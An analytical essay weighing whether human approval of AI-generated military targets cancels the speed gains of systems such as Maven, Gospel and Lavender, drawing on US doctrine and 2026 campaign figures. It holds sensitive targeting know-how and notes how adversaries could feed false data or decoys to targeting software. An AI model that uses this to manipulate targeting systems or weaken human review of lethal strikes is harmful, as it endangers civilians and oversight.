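# Do approval safeguards cancel the military value of AI target generation?

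## How a target is found, developed, approved and struck

AI target generation is the use of software to detect, classify and propose people, vehicles or sites as possible targets for attack. Israel has used it in Gaza and the United States in its 2026 war on Iran. Most armed forces that use it still require a person to approve each strike. Some add approval safeguards, which are required steps, such as a second reviewer or a written reason, that make the approval a real check. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing feared people would be unable to keep up with the machine's pace. Others argue that careful approval gives back the time the machine saved and so cancels its military value. A third view is that the software saves time earlier, in finding and preparing targets, so a slow final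 decision sacrifices little of that value. The disagreement depends largely on the difference between delay, the time one target waits before a force can strike it, and throughput, the number of targets a process can handle in a given time. A slow approval step always adds delay, but whether it lowers throughput depends on the rest of the process.

The American process is the best documented. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, divides it into six phases. A commander sets objectives and guidance. Staffs develop and rank targets, then match weapons to them. The commander decides what to attack and assigns forces. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess the results to inform the next round. In practice, the phases overlap. British and NATO procedure follows much the same structure, according to *Modern Targeting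 in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a study for the London defence institute RUSI.

Allies do not fully agree on what a target is. The definition in NATO's *AJP-3.9* includes areas and groups of people, and the United States has entered a reservation to it. In American usage, a target is an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, so an analyst who knows what a building is must still find out what it does for the enemy.

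### Deliberate, dynamic and time-sensitive targeting

Deliberate targeting covers targets that a staff has planned to strike, often days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting covers targets that appear, or that the force locates, during operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. Either kind of target can be labeled "time-sensitive", which means that the force has only a short time to strike it or that it poses an urgent danger, and that the commander will divert aircraft and sensors from other work to deal with it. In the American system, only the joint force commander, who commands all the services' forces in an operation, can grant that status.

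Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much time the staff has before the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* says it is a mistake to equate deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. A staff may watch an ordinary building for weeks and treat it as a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives. A bridge scheduled for destruction at a set hour can become urgent when enemy troops reach it early.

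An enemy ballistic missile force offers an example of each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list its parts as launch vehicles, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores, deployment areas and the roads that serve them. A hypothetical fuel store and launcher show how the steps differ.

### The fuel store

Work on a target such as the fuel store can begin in peacetime. American regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans, and Israel, as Tollast and colleagues note, "banks" targets with the help of AI before a conflict. A force with such a target bank can start a war with much of the preparation already done.

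Analysts first treat the missile force as a system and ask what the fuel store contributes to it. One measure is depth, the time between disrupting a target and seeing an effect on the enemy. If the launchers already hold three weeks' fuel, burning the store will do little in a two-week war. They also estimate how quickly the enemy could repair the store or find a substitute.

Detection happens when, for example, satellite images show storage tanks, a fence and tanker lorries. Identification means establishing that the tanks hold missile fuel rather than, say, heating oil, and that the missile force draws on them. Analysts record what they learn about the site in an electronic target folder, which stays in use for the rest of the process.

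Target development is the work of filling that folder: identifying, describing and locating the target, choosing aimpoints and estimating collateral damage. The Americans divide it into basic, intermediate and advanced stages, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B*, an instruction on development standards, has annexes with the details. Basic development gives the store an identity and a minimum of data. Sorrell, in *Modernizing Army Target Development*, an article by an Army targeting officer, describes intermediate development as initial identification and characterisation, and advanced development as three tasks in a set order:

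1. Weaponeering, which works out what kind of weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage.
2. Aimpoint selection, in which certified specialists measure the exact point of impact in three dimensions.
3. The collateral damage estimate, which sets out the likely harm to civilians and civilian property nearby.

The order matters because an aimpoint is specific to a particular weapon and a particular part of the target, and the estimate depends on both. If planners later switch to a larger bomb, they need a new estimate. Advanced development is also laborious, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets ranked high enough to justify the effort. Software that lengthens the list of possible targets therefore does not necessarily lengthen the list of targets ready to strike.

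A board must validate the store before it can be added to the joint target list. The board asks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when and how a force may fire. A military lawyer advises the commander and the staff on these points but does not make the decision. The board may clear the store for attack with restrictions, such as a ban on a certain munition. Hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list, which the staff must keep up to date.

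American staffs "nominate" a target more than once, first for development and later for attack in a given period. Here, a nomination means any proposed target that no authorised person has yet approved. The fuel store competes with nominations from the other services for a place on a ranked list. Planners draw a line across the draft list where they expect aircraft and munitions to run out. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list.

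The store next enters the air tasking order, the document that sets each unit's flights and targets for a 24-hour period. An order normally takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so headquarters is working on about five at once, from one in early planning to one whose results analysts are still assessing. After the strike, those analysts assess whether the bombs hit the tanks, whether the store still works, and whether its loss has affected the missile force. They may recommend a second attack.

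### The launcher

The launcher is different because the staff knows that such vehicles exist but not where this one is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use mobile ballistic missiles as an example of a time-sensitive target. Planners can still do much of the work early. They can study the vehicle type, choose suitable weapons, rank launchers against other targets, settle who may order an attack and keep armed aircraft waiting. The manual's advice is to do "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance".

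Once operations begin, the staff follows a sequence that American officers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A drone or radar picks up something that might be a launcher. The staff points other sensors at it to confirm what it is and fix its position precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. They also estimate its dwell time, which is how long it will stay where a weapon can reach it. They must then track it by keeping it in view. If the vehicle drives under a bridge and the sensors lose it, the staff has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

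The "target" step compresses most of the work that took days for the fuel store. Officers validate the launcher, compare its position with the no-strike list, check the rules of engagement, choose a weapon and an aimpoint, estimate collateral damage, clear the area of friendly forces and obtain approval. Lawyers have to give their advice in the same interval. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps and recommends doing parts of it in parallel with the earlier ones. When the aircraft that spots the launcher also carries a suitable weapon, the sequence can require only a few exchanges between the crew and a controller.

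Haste has drawbacks even when the target is genuine. For both kinds of targeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require at least enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, but a staff may know less about the launcher than about the fuel store at the time of attack. Planners give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, the nearest aircraft may carry the wrong bomb, and its crew may fly with less protection against air defences. Diverting the aircraft may also leave its planned target intact that day.

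An hour of deliberation therefore fits within the days already needed to plan a strike on the fuel store, but it shortens the time left to strike the launcher before it moves.

### Who approves

The power to approve a given kind of strike is called target engagement authority, and it belongs to a post or rank. For planned American strikes, it starts with the joint force commander, who approves the ranked target list or delegates that task. The Air Force prefers delegation to the air component commander, who runs the air campaign and has the targeting specialists close by. Once the list is approved and the order is issued, authority to engage normally passes to the crews flying the missions, within the limits of their orders.

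For dynamic targets, the air commander may pass the authority down to the director of the air operations centre or the head of its combat operations division. As a rule of thumb, it sits with officers who have the best picture of the situation and direct contact with the crew. If the expected collateral damage exceeds a set threshold, the case goes up to the secretary of defense or the president.

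In Britain, the Targeting and Effects Directive defines what forces may attack and who may make which decisions. Ministers and senior officials reserve the most sensitive decisions, and Tollast and colleagues stress that this requires reliable communications from the top of the ministry to the front line. Where a strike may kill civilians, staff must quantify and reduce the risk, and an authorised person must then accept what remains. How much risk a commander will accept depends on the operation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that in a major campaign a commander might tolerate more risk to attack weapons of mass destruction faster, whereas a limited operation might call for slower coordination.

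### What Maven, Gospel and Lavender put in front of a person

The software in these wars is mostly decision support systems, which process data and offer suggestions to people. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" assumes the systems help human judgement, which they may not. They add that outsiders can rarely establish what part a system played in a particular strike.

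The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, merges many streams of intelligence on one map. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington research institute, describes yellow boxes around objects that image-recognition models have found in live drone or satellite video. The user can review the machine's label, select the object as a target, compare ranked options for striking it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Language-model assistants answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. CSIS relied on public demonstrations, interviews, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents. These are better evidence of what the software allows than of how carefully staffs used it in war, so CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed decisions without loss of rigour is open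 to dispute, and the critics at the Washington hearing dispute it. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 people use the system, as Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The department's AI chief credited it with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

Gospel, an Israeli system, produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. The Israeli military has named the tool on its website, but the contents of the lists are less certain. A 2024 Human Rights Watch analysis, drawing on media reports, gives four categories: military sites, tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the army allegedly struck to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Accounts of how the software chooses among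 buildings are mostly inference.

Lavender, another Israeli system, reportedly scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and officers set the score above which a person may become a target. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), the investigation that brought the system to public attention, alleged that the army used it to mark suspects for assassination with little human oversight. The military calls it a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", which would make it a reference tool for analysts. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 talk in which a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, described software "for finding new terrorists". The program starts with people the army already suspects and searches the wider population for others with similar traits. Going by a book by the unit's commander, these traits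 might include sharing a chat group with a suspect or changing phones often. Human Rights Watch believes the talk was about Lavender or a similar system, which counts against the military's description but does not show how officers used the scores. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

### Approving a nomination and checking it

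Approving a nominated target means deciding, with the authority to do so, that a force may strike it. Checking is a separate task, in which someone tests whether the description of the target is true. The same officer may do both within a minute, or may approve the target without anyone ever checking it.

American doctrine treats vetting as a separate, optional step in which intelligence agencies test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else, or that have both civilian and military uses. They oppose vetting every target, arguing that this would overload the agencies and draw effort away from the doubtful cases. A commander may attack a target even if the agencies' response is unfavourable.

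Validation covers mostly different questions. The U.S. Air Force's list includes whether the target fits the commander's aims, whether striking it would be lawful, how the public might react and what would happen if it were left alone. Suppose the missile force handed the imaginary fuel store to a heating company a year ago. A board working from the old folder could answer all of these questions in good faith and still validate a civilian site. Validation should also establish whether the target still belongs to the enemy system. That check would expose the error, but only if someone had looked at the tanks recently.

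On Maven's screen, reviewing the label in a yellow box is a narrow check, because the reviewer may confirm that the object is a lorry without learning whose it is or what it carries. Ordering the strike is an approval. With Lavender, if the reports are right, an officer who sets the threshold makes a rule about a whole class of people, and a check would mean reading the evidence on each person. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Proof that a person had approved every strike would not answer that charge, because the charge concerns what the person did before approving. An approval safeguard is a rule that requires the approver, or a colleague, to do some checking before the approval.

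## The argument that checking defeats the purpose of machine speed

Some officers and analysts believe that a real check before each strike would cancel most of the benefit of AI target generation. They make three arguments, each of which can stand without the others. First, a reviewer must either repeat the machine's work, which wastes its speed, or not repeat it, which adds delay without protection. Second, a process that waits for a person can run no faster than that person. Third, an enemy who skips the checks will strike first.

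### Redoing the work or signing it off

A 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, an American national security news site, gives the clearest version of the dilemma. It describes hypothetical software that turns intercepted signals, imagery, network traffic and records of people's daily movements into a list of targets, which an officer must review before any strike. If the officer works through all that material again, the software serves little purpose, but without that work the officer's review serves little purpose either.

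In practice, there is too much material and the operation is moving too fast for the officer to do more than a "sanity check". The officer can see whether the targets look roughly like the expected kind and throw out obvious blunders, but cannot establish that the software reasoned correctly. Under pressure to keep up, officers start approving targets without really checking them, as reportedly happened with Lavender in Gaza. The review then delays the force without protecting anyone, which the essayist calls "the worst of both options".

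The essay also draws on a case that did not involve AI. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain American government cloud systems and hired "digital escorts" in the United States to enter the engineers' changes. The escorts were less skilled than the engineers and often did not understand what they were entering, which made their review worthless. But Microsoft could have hired escorts who understood the code. The case shows that an approver needs the skill and time to judge the work, but it does not show that approvers inevitably lack them.

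The essayist's conclusion is milder than the dilemma. Reviewers still catch errors, including obvious ones that software is bad at recognising. The essayist considers this the most important reason to keep reviewers for now, but expects such errors to become rarer. Where people review the output in name only, the essayist proposes that the force either slow the system or narrow its task until a person can review the output, or admit that the machine is deciding and design controls and accountability for that. In proposing the first remedy, the essayist concedes that a useful review can fall between redoing the work and simply signing it off.

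### When checking is cheaper than finding

The argument holds only if checking an answer takes about as much effort as finding it. Checking often takes much less. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers, both larger than one, whose product is 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 times 97 works.

Searching for a missile launcher can work the same way. Suppose analysts would need one minute to inspect each of 10,000 squares of satellite imagery, or about 167 hours in total. If software flags 40 squares and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, the review takes under seven hours. Nearly all of the time is still saved because nobody looks at the 9,960 squares that the software rejected. The reviewer will not notice any launchers the software missed, so the force loses those targets, but these misses do not put a civilian lorry on the strike list. According to Perry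 World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, people would "in a perfect world" hand the technical detail to the software and spend more of their time on matters such as compliance with the law of war.

The best-known claim that people are the bottleneck comes from Israel. In *The Human-Machine Team*, Brigadier General Y.S. (2021), a pseudonym of Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, imagined a war with Hezbollah for which the army would have 80,000 targets ready and add 1,500 more each day. He thought that preparing so many targets by hand would take thousands of investigators several years, and that within weeks or months the army could not know which of them were still relevant. He saw a human bottleneck both in locating new targets and in approving them, and other bottlenecks in processing large amounts of data and in connecting intelligence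 staffs with the units that fire. He did not propose removing people, and described the resulting decisions as "mutual" between person and machine.

Sariel explains why finding targets by hand is slow, but he gives no figures for approval. A rough calculation suggests that approval requires far less labor. Spending twenty minutes checking each of 1,500 daily targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. According to Tollast and colleagues, one European general wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, which would require 125 reviewers. These figures exclude supervisors, lawyers and time spent waiting for information. Still, they are small compared with thousands of investigators working for years, and an army that wanted the checks could probably staff them.

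Sariel's book also gives a reason to want approval checks. He writes that a match of 70% or 80% is usually good enough when developers test a targeting model on data it was not trained on. He does not define a match, but if it meant that 20% to 30% of nominations were wrong, a machine producing 1,500 a day would produce 300 to 450 wrong ones.

Checking is quick only when the evidence is in a form that a reviewer can test. A reviewer can test a picture of a launcher, but may not be able to test a score that describes a person as a probable militant. Sariel describes models that combine a few strong clues with hundreds or even thousands of weak ones, such as frequent changes of address. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that a man has moved house three times, but the doubtful step is inferring from many innocent facts that he belongs to an armed group. Testing that inference would take different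 evidence, perhaps an intercepted order or an informant's report, and getting it could take as long as an ordinary investigation. The argument is therefore close to correct for targets like these, and a rule that gave every nomination twenty minutes of review would accomplish much more for vehicles than for people.

The reviewer also needs to see more than the machine's summary. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes a scenario in which an officer approving a strike on a vessel has time to read the software's confidence score but not to ask what accounts for the remaining six percent. She approves the strike without knowing whether the radio emitter that the software picked up is really on the ship in the image, or whether the training data included that type of hull from that angle. Both questions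 can be answered, and testers could settle the second before the software reached her.

Some checks take little staff time but need equipment that is in short supply. Tollast and colleagues point out that direction-finding, which locates a radio or radar by its signals, becomes less accurate at long range, and that an enemy can broadcast false signals. Unless the suspected target is in a remote and empty area, the staff will want images from aircraft or satellites before a strike, and other units will want the same sensors. A reviewer might wait an hour for a drone and then need one minute with its video. Removing the reviewer would save only that minute, because the force would still have to wait for the drone unless it gave up the second look at the target.

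A second look need not involve a person. Tollast and colleagues describe a drone that investigates something a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, all within seconds. This is a real check in that the new evidence could contradict the old. It would probably work better against a stale report or a false radio signal than against a well-made decoy, which is built to look right to any person or machine that inspects it. Human sanity checks have the same weakness because they mainly catch targets that look odd.

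### The human decision as a speed limit

The ceiling argument is that human review limits the speed of targeting whether or not reviewers catch any mistakes. American officers often describe combat decisions with the strategist John Boyd's "OODA loop": observe, orient, decide, act. The Cipher Brief essay argues that AI can shrink the first two steps almost to nothing, but the whole loop still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision.

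White (2026), deputy director of a strategy centre at the U.S. Army War College, expects the "decide" step to disappear where events move fastest. In what he calls "predict-act", the commander sets a confidence threshold beforehand, and the software acts as soon as its confidence passes it. He says this already happens with the Phalanx gun and the Aegis system, which defend ships against missiles.

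Two of White's colleagues at the college, Hill and Gerras, predicted in a 2024 essay that officers who stayed in the loop during a high-intensity war would face decisions faster than they could make them. Each late decision would make the next one more out of date. The officers might then improvise by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the software, or changing its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reached them. Hill and Gerras compare them to the heroine of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, who hides chocolates in her hat when the conveyor belt outruns her. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates go by and has the belt sped up. A commander who sees an empty approval queue could make the same mistake. Hill and Gerras support their prediction with psychology and the testimony of Lavender users, but nobody has yet fought the kind of war they describe.

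The argument is right that once finding a target takes no time, further improvements in finding it cannot make the process faster. It does not follow that the reviewer has cancelled the gain. If finding a target took ten hours and approving it took one, instant detection would cut the total from eleven hours to one. Approval would then account for the entire delay, and the process would still be eleven times as fast as before. (Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law: the time taken by the parts you do not speed up limits the gain from the part you do.)

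A staff can also make more decisions by adding reviewers, even if each person works no faster. If each decision takes twenty minutes, ten reviewers can make thirty an hour, provided all ten have the authority to approve targets. Hill and Gerras reply that it is hard to find help when everyone needs it. That is true once a queue has formed, but an army can train reviewers and delegate authority before a war. If it lets only one general or minister approve targets, it creates an avoidable bottleneck.

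Approval limits the speed of strikes only when every other step is faster, and in a large war many steps may be slower. Tollast and colleagues note that staffs have to decide whether to jam an air defence radar from the air or provoke it into transmitting and then destroy it. They also have to consult other headquarters and find out whether a mobile phone mast that helps enemy drones also serves friendly troops or civilians. A planned air strike still has to go through the tasking order, which takes days. The figures for machine speed in The Cipher Brief essay come from computer security, where an industry tracker found that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack on it fell from a year in about 2021 to a day in 2026. An hour spent reviewing a repair could matter a great deal there, but the essay has no comparable figures for air or artillery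 strikes, where the weapon still has to travel.

In some cases, human approval does limit speed too much. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a gun that could not fire until someone had considered the decision would be useless. But the software then has the fairly narrow task of determining whether a fast object is heading for the ship. It can do this from the object's speed and course, which would not show whether a parked lorry is carrying rockets or flour.

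White himself is uneasy about predict-act. An enemy could feed false data to the sensors to provoke a predictable attack, and software trained on past events may fail to recognize something new. He cites the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing trading algorithms wiped roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, and fears that the automated forces of two nuclear powers could escalate in the same way. He wants commanders to require near-certainty in a murky crisis, accept less in fast defensive fighting, and default to restraint when the system's confidence is low.

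Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also want to move human judgement earlier. They object to "meaningful human control" because it assumes that people will micromanage machines of limited ability, and they think it holds back military advantages. Their model is a commander who gives trusted subordinates a purpose, limits and an acceptable level of risk, then lets them act. This is a serious answer to the ceiling argument, since judgement exercised before a battle causes no delay during it. But advance rules about which kinds of things a force may strike do not settle whether a particular building is one of them, which was the problem with the fuel store that had passed to a heating company.

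### An enemy who does not wait

Officers in Britain often made the competition argument to Tollast and colleagues. They said that Britain's and NATO's enemies do not feel bound by legal and ethical rules, so slowing one's own operations to follow them creates an unacceptable battlefield risk. Some doubted that targeting needed such rigorous safeguards. The RUSI study does not give the number who held this view, and its interviewees were not a random sample, but it establishes that the view is common among people who work on British targeting.

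The US Department of War (2026) applied similar reasoning to buying and using AI in a memorandum of January 9, 2026. The department described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told its staff to regard moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean how far a system does what people intend. It calls for deployment of the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, monthly reports on deployment speed, and a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. It lists testing and certification among the "blockers". The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said in a speech that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

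The memorandum is about how fast the department adopts AI. It does not tell commanders to stop approving strikes, although one of its seven projects would develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". Faster adoption affects approval indirectly, by making a good review more valuable. Software that reaches units after less testing will probably make more mistakes that nobody has found yet, and the reviewer will be the last person who can catch them.

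Competition with an enemy that skips checks is an argument against checking only when the two sides are racing each other. Two artillery batteries that have located each other are in a race, and a minute may decide it. Striking a fuel store is not a race, because the store does not shoot back. A mobile launcher can escape if the check takes longer than the launcher stays in place, but how long it stays does not depend on whether the enemy puts its own strikes through legal review.

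The argument also assumes that the enemy's unchecked strikes hit worthwhile targets. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns that opponents will corrupt data, craft inputs that fool the software and use electronic warfare, which would turn reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Tollast and colleagues add that false signals could lead a force to waste ammunition and sensor time. Even an army that cared nothing for civilians would have reason to make sure it was not firing expensive missiles at decoys, so an enemy without legal restraints may well have some checks. It could still save time by not assessing whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The side that ignores the law therefore keeps some advantage in speed, though a smaller one than a comparison between instant attack and slow approval suggests.

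Nobody has shown how large a disadvantage approval creates in practice. The Cipher Brief essay says that adversaries "may not accept the same ceiling" and argues from what would follow if they did not, but it offers no evidence of how long any foreign army takes to approve a strike. Tollast and colleagues observe that the speed and scale of targeting in Gaza and Iran were historic, and that neither war can yet count as a strategic victory. That is a fair warning against treating speed as success, but it does not settle the matter, because nobody knows how either campaign would have gone with slower approval.

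### Safeguards that are meant to save time

British planners have tried to avoid choosing between checking and speed. In May 2025 the government announced the Digital Targeting Web, a programme to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces. Slides that the programme's team showed to industry in March 2026 included the principle that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Assurance here means establishing that a system is reliable enough to use. Another principle was "automation by default, human by exception".

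Tollast and colleagues reply that the principle on assurance rests on a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. Legal reviews, technical checks and security protocols add steps that take time, so they could not speed up a targeting cycle even if software performed them.

The argument holds for any step between a nomination and the strike, but it is less convincing for work that a force completes beforehand. Lawyers can settle in advance which weapons a unit may use near which buildings, staff can keep the no-strike list up to date, and testers can measure how often the software mistakes a bus for a launcher. None of this has to happen while a target is in view. An officer who has the results may be able to decide in a minute on a case that would otherwise have gone to a higher headquarters. Assurance can therefore speed up operations even though it adds to the total work.

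The word "must" makes the British principle too strict, because taken literally it would rule out any safeguard that took time when the strike was due, including another check of the fuel tanks. Other officials at the ministry told Tollast and colleagues that they had a more modest aim, to increase the speed and capacity of targeting "while maintaining quality". That wording would allow checks that are worth the delay.

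## The argument that the gains come before approval

The opposing view is that approval can stay slow because software saves so much time earlier. This assumes that target development used to be the main constraint. Forces often ran short of developed targets in past air campaigns, which supports the assumption. The figures officials cite to show that software has relieved the shortage are weaker evidence, and several compare unlike things.

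### Why developed targets were scarce

Air forces often run out of targets. In *The Continued Evolution of Air Force Targeting*, Smith, an officer in an Air Force intelligence squadron, reviews six American air campaigns between 1995 and 2018. He concludes that in every campaign since the 1991 Gulf War that achieved its objectives, air commanders noted a lack of worthwhile planned targets. For Kosovo in 1999, planners started ten months early and had 250 targets, but the list had to grow to 976 during the 78-day war. Before the 2011 intervention in Libya, they had 21 days, and many of the American records on Libyan military sites were two decades old. When Islamic State declared its caliphate in 2014, the United States had no validated targets for it, and the coalition then went more than a year without a deliberate targeting campaign.

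Israel also ran short of targets during its 34-day war with Hezbollah in 2006, when its generals complained that "the bank has run out of targets", according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. In 2019 the government announced a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts to build up the target bank before the next war, as Noah Sylvia explains in a RUSI commentary. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior American military official says the pattern is general, with staff working through much of their target list about two weeks into a conflict and commanders then demanding more.

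The shortage arose partly because sensors collected more than analysts could examine. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled "leaving a lot of information on the floor" because there were too few analysts (Schogol 2026, *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*). Some drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock, and nobody watched the footage. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. That figure overstates the shortage, since analysts don't need to study every image of empty ocean, but without software they have to decide where to look before they know where the targets are.

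Analysts also lost time to the separate systems that Maven later replaced. Some had to collect printouts from terminals in different places, and staff moved detections from one system to another by hand.

Trained people were also scarce. After the Gulf War, the US Air Force abolished its career field for targeting officers and reduced training. By the time of the Kosovo war, it was short of analysts who could study imagery, develop targets and assess damage. In the air campaign over Libya, one American targeting centre produced 78% of the coalition's targeting materials because many of the other members could produce few of their own.

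Software can help with all of these, but it cannot create worthwhile targets where the enemy has none. Smith notes that in Afghanistan in 2001 there was little of strategic importance to bomb apart from individual leaders. He suspects that the constant shortages come partly from inadequate planning and partly from enemies who disperse, hide and recover. Insofar as the enemy causes the shortages, a faster search will mostly find less valuable targets.

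### How much time went on gathering data

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in a March 2026 interview that before such software his colleagues spent "like 3 percent of our time" on analysis and 97% getting the data together. These figures are the recollection of the man who built the programme, and he did not present them as a measurement.

Suppose he is roughly right, and a batch of targets takes 100 hours, 97 of them spent gathering data. Software that gathered the data ten times faster would cut the total to 12.7 hours, nearly an eightfold gain. The staff could then double their analysis time, from three hours to six, and still finish more than six times as fast as before.

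The claim that a force can add much more checking and still be much faster depends on gathering having taken nearly all of the time, and nobody has published a time study that would settle whether it did. If gathering took only 70 of the 100 hours, the same software would cut the total to 37 hours, and doubling the analysis would raise it to 67. The force would then be only one and a half times as fast as at the start.

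### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the Maven Smart System. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's "time-critical targeting cell", which had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

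The exercises cover the whole sequence from finding possible targets to firing at them. They begin with simple simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers attend, and they improve the software in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to correct it. To study how the army managed to build the system, Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. She does not define "performance" or describe a test in which the two cells did the same task.

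Smith's account of the same war makes the comparison look worse. He describes the Air Force's 2003 dynamic targeting cell as a team of 25 that developed more than 3,000 targets in three weeks and assigned more than 2,000 of them for attack. If this is the cell Probasco means, the two cells were about the same size, and her 2,000 people must include a much larger support staff. A fair comparison would then also count the people who supported the corps, including satellite operators and the staff of at least 21 companies that worked on the software. The 2003 cell was also hunting an enemy who was trying to hide.

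Some retellings have made the claim even stronger. An article published by Newcastle University (2026) says that the corps used AI to cut a team of 2,000 to 20. Probasco compared two organisations two decades apart and did not describe anyone cutting a team.

There is still reasonable evidence that a small group with good software can do work that once needed many more people, but no reliable figure for how many more. CSIS repeats the comparison and adds that Maven has improved a great deal since. It also cites an anonymous official's claim, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models added a further fivefold gain. Neither figure comes with an explanation of what was timed.

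Probasco helps show where the time went. She writes that without Maven the process was manual, from collecting the data to matching munitions and "granting permission". Maven also carries each request up the chain of command, so some of the gain came during approval, because requests spent less time in transit. That saving does not require commanders to think any faster. The corps's leaders want more than this, and hope for 1,000 good decisions an hour.

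### Strike rates over Libya and Iran

Hart (2025) writes in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO struggled to deal with 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya. Hart is a retired air vice-marshal and intelligence officer who now advises Oracle, which sells cloud computing. He blames the small pool of accredited targeting staff, slow data systems, and the legal and policy friction of a multinational alliance. He thinks cloud computing and AI could raise capacity more than tenfold without more staff.

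Hart is probably right that a lack of aircraft was not the only reason for the low rate, but the other reasons went beyond staff work. According to Smith, the coalition exhausted the air defence sites and ammunition stores on its initial list within days. One American general recalled that no more than four US fighters operated over Libya at a time. Libyan troops hid in cities and switched to the same kinds of vehicle that the rebels drove, and the coalition took care to avoid killing civilians. Better software would have helped with the stale records and the search for disguised vehicles, but would not have supplied more aircraft.

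In Iran in 2026 the rates were far higher. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to CSIS. In a sworn declaration quoted by Schogol, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military had used AI to deliver more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that the total had reached 5,500 strikes by the eleventh day.

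Israel bombed Iran at the same time and at a similar rate. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, conservatively estimates that Israel hit about 2,000 targets in the first four days. It warns that the two militaries published different kinds of figures. A "target" may be a whole base or one building on it, and a "strike" may mean one bomb or several. Stanley's ratio is about one munition per target, so some of his targets were probably separate points on a single site.

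CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not say which earlier campaign it means. Tollast and colleagues describe the American campaign as having a sustained tempo not seen since the invasion of Iraq in 2003. If so, the United States had approached that tempo 14 years before Project Maven began. It had prepared thoroughly then, too. Smith reports that the 2003 plan drew on a decade of operations against Iraq and listed 4,000 potential targets, and that experts reviewed every selected target and aimpoint at two conferences before the war.

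Tollast and colleagues give a similar explanation for Iran, writing that the scale of the attack "was only possible" because the attackers had brought together decades of data. The daily totals fit this explanation. If the published figures are comparable, American forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and averaged roughly 330 a day over the next three. A force working from a target bank would hit the prepared targets first and then slow down, but it would also slow down if its aircraft and crews could not keep up the first day's pace.

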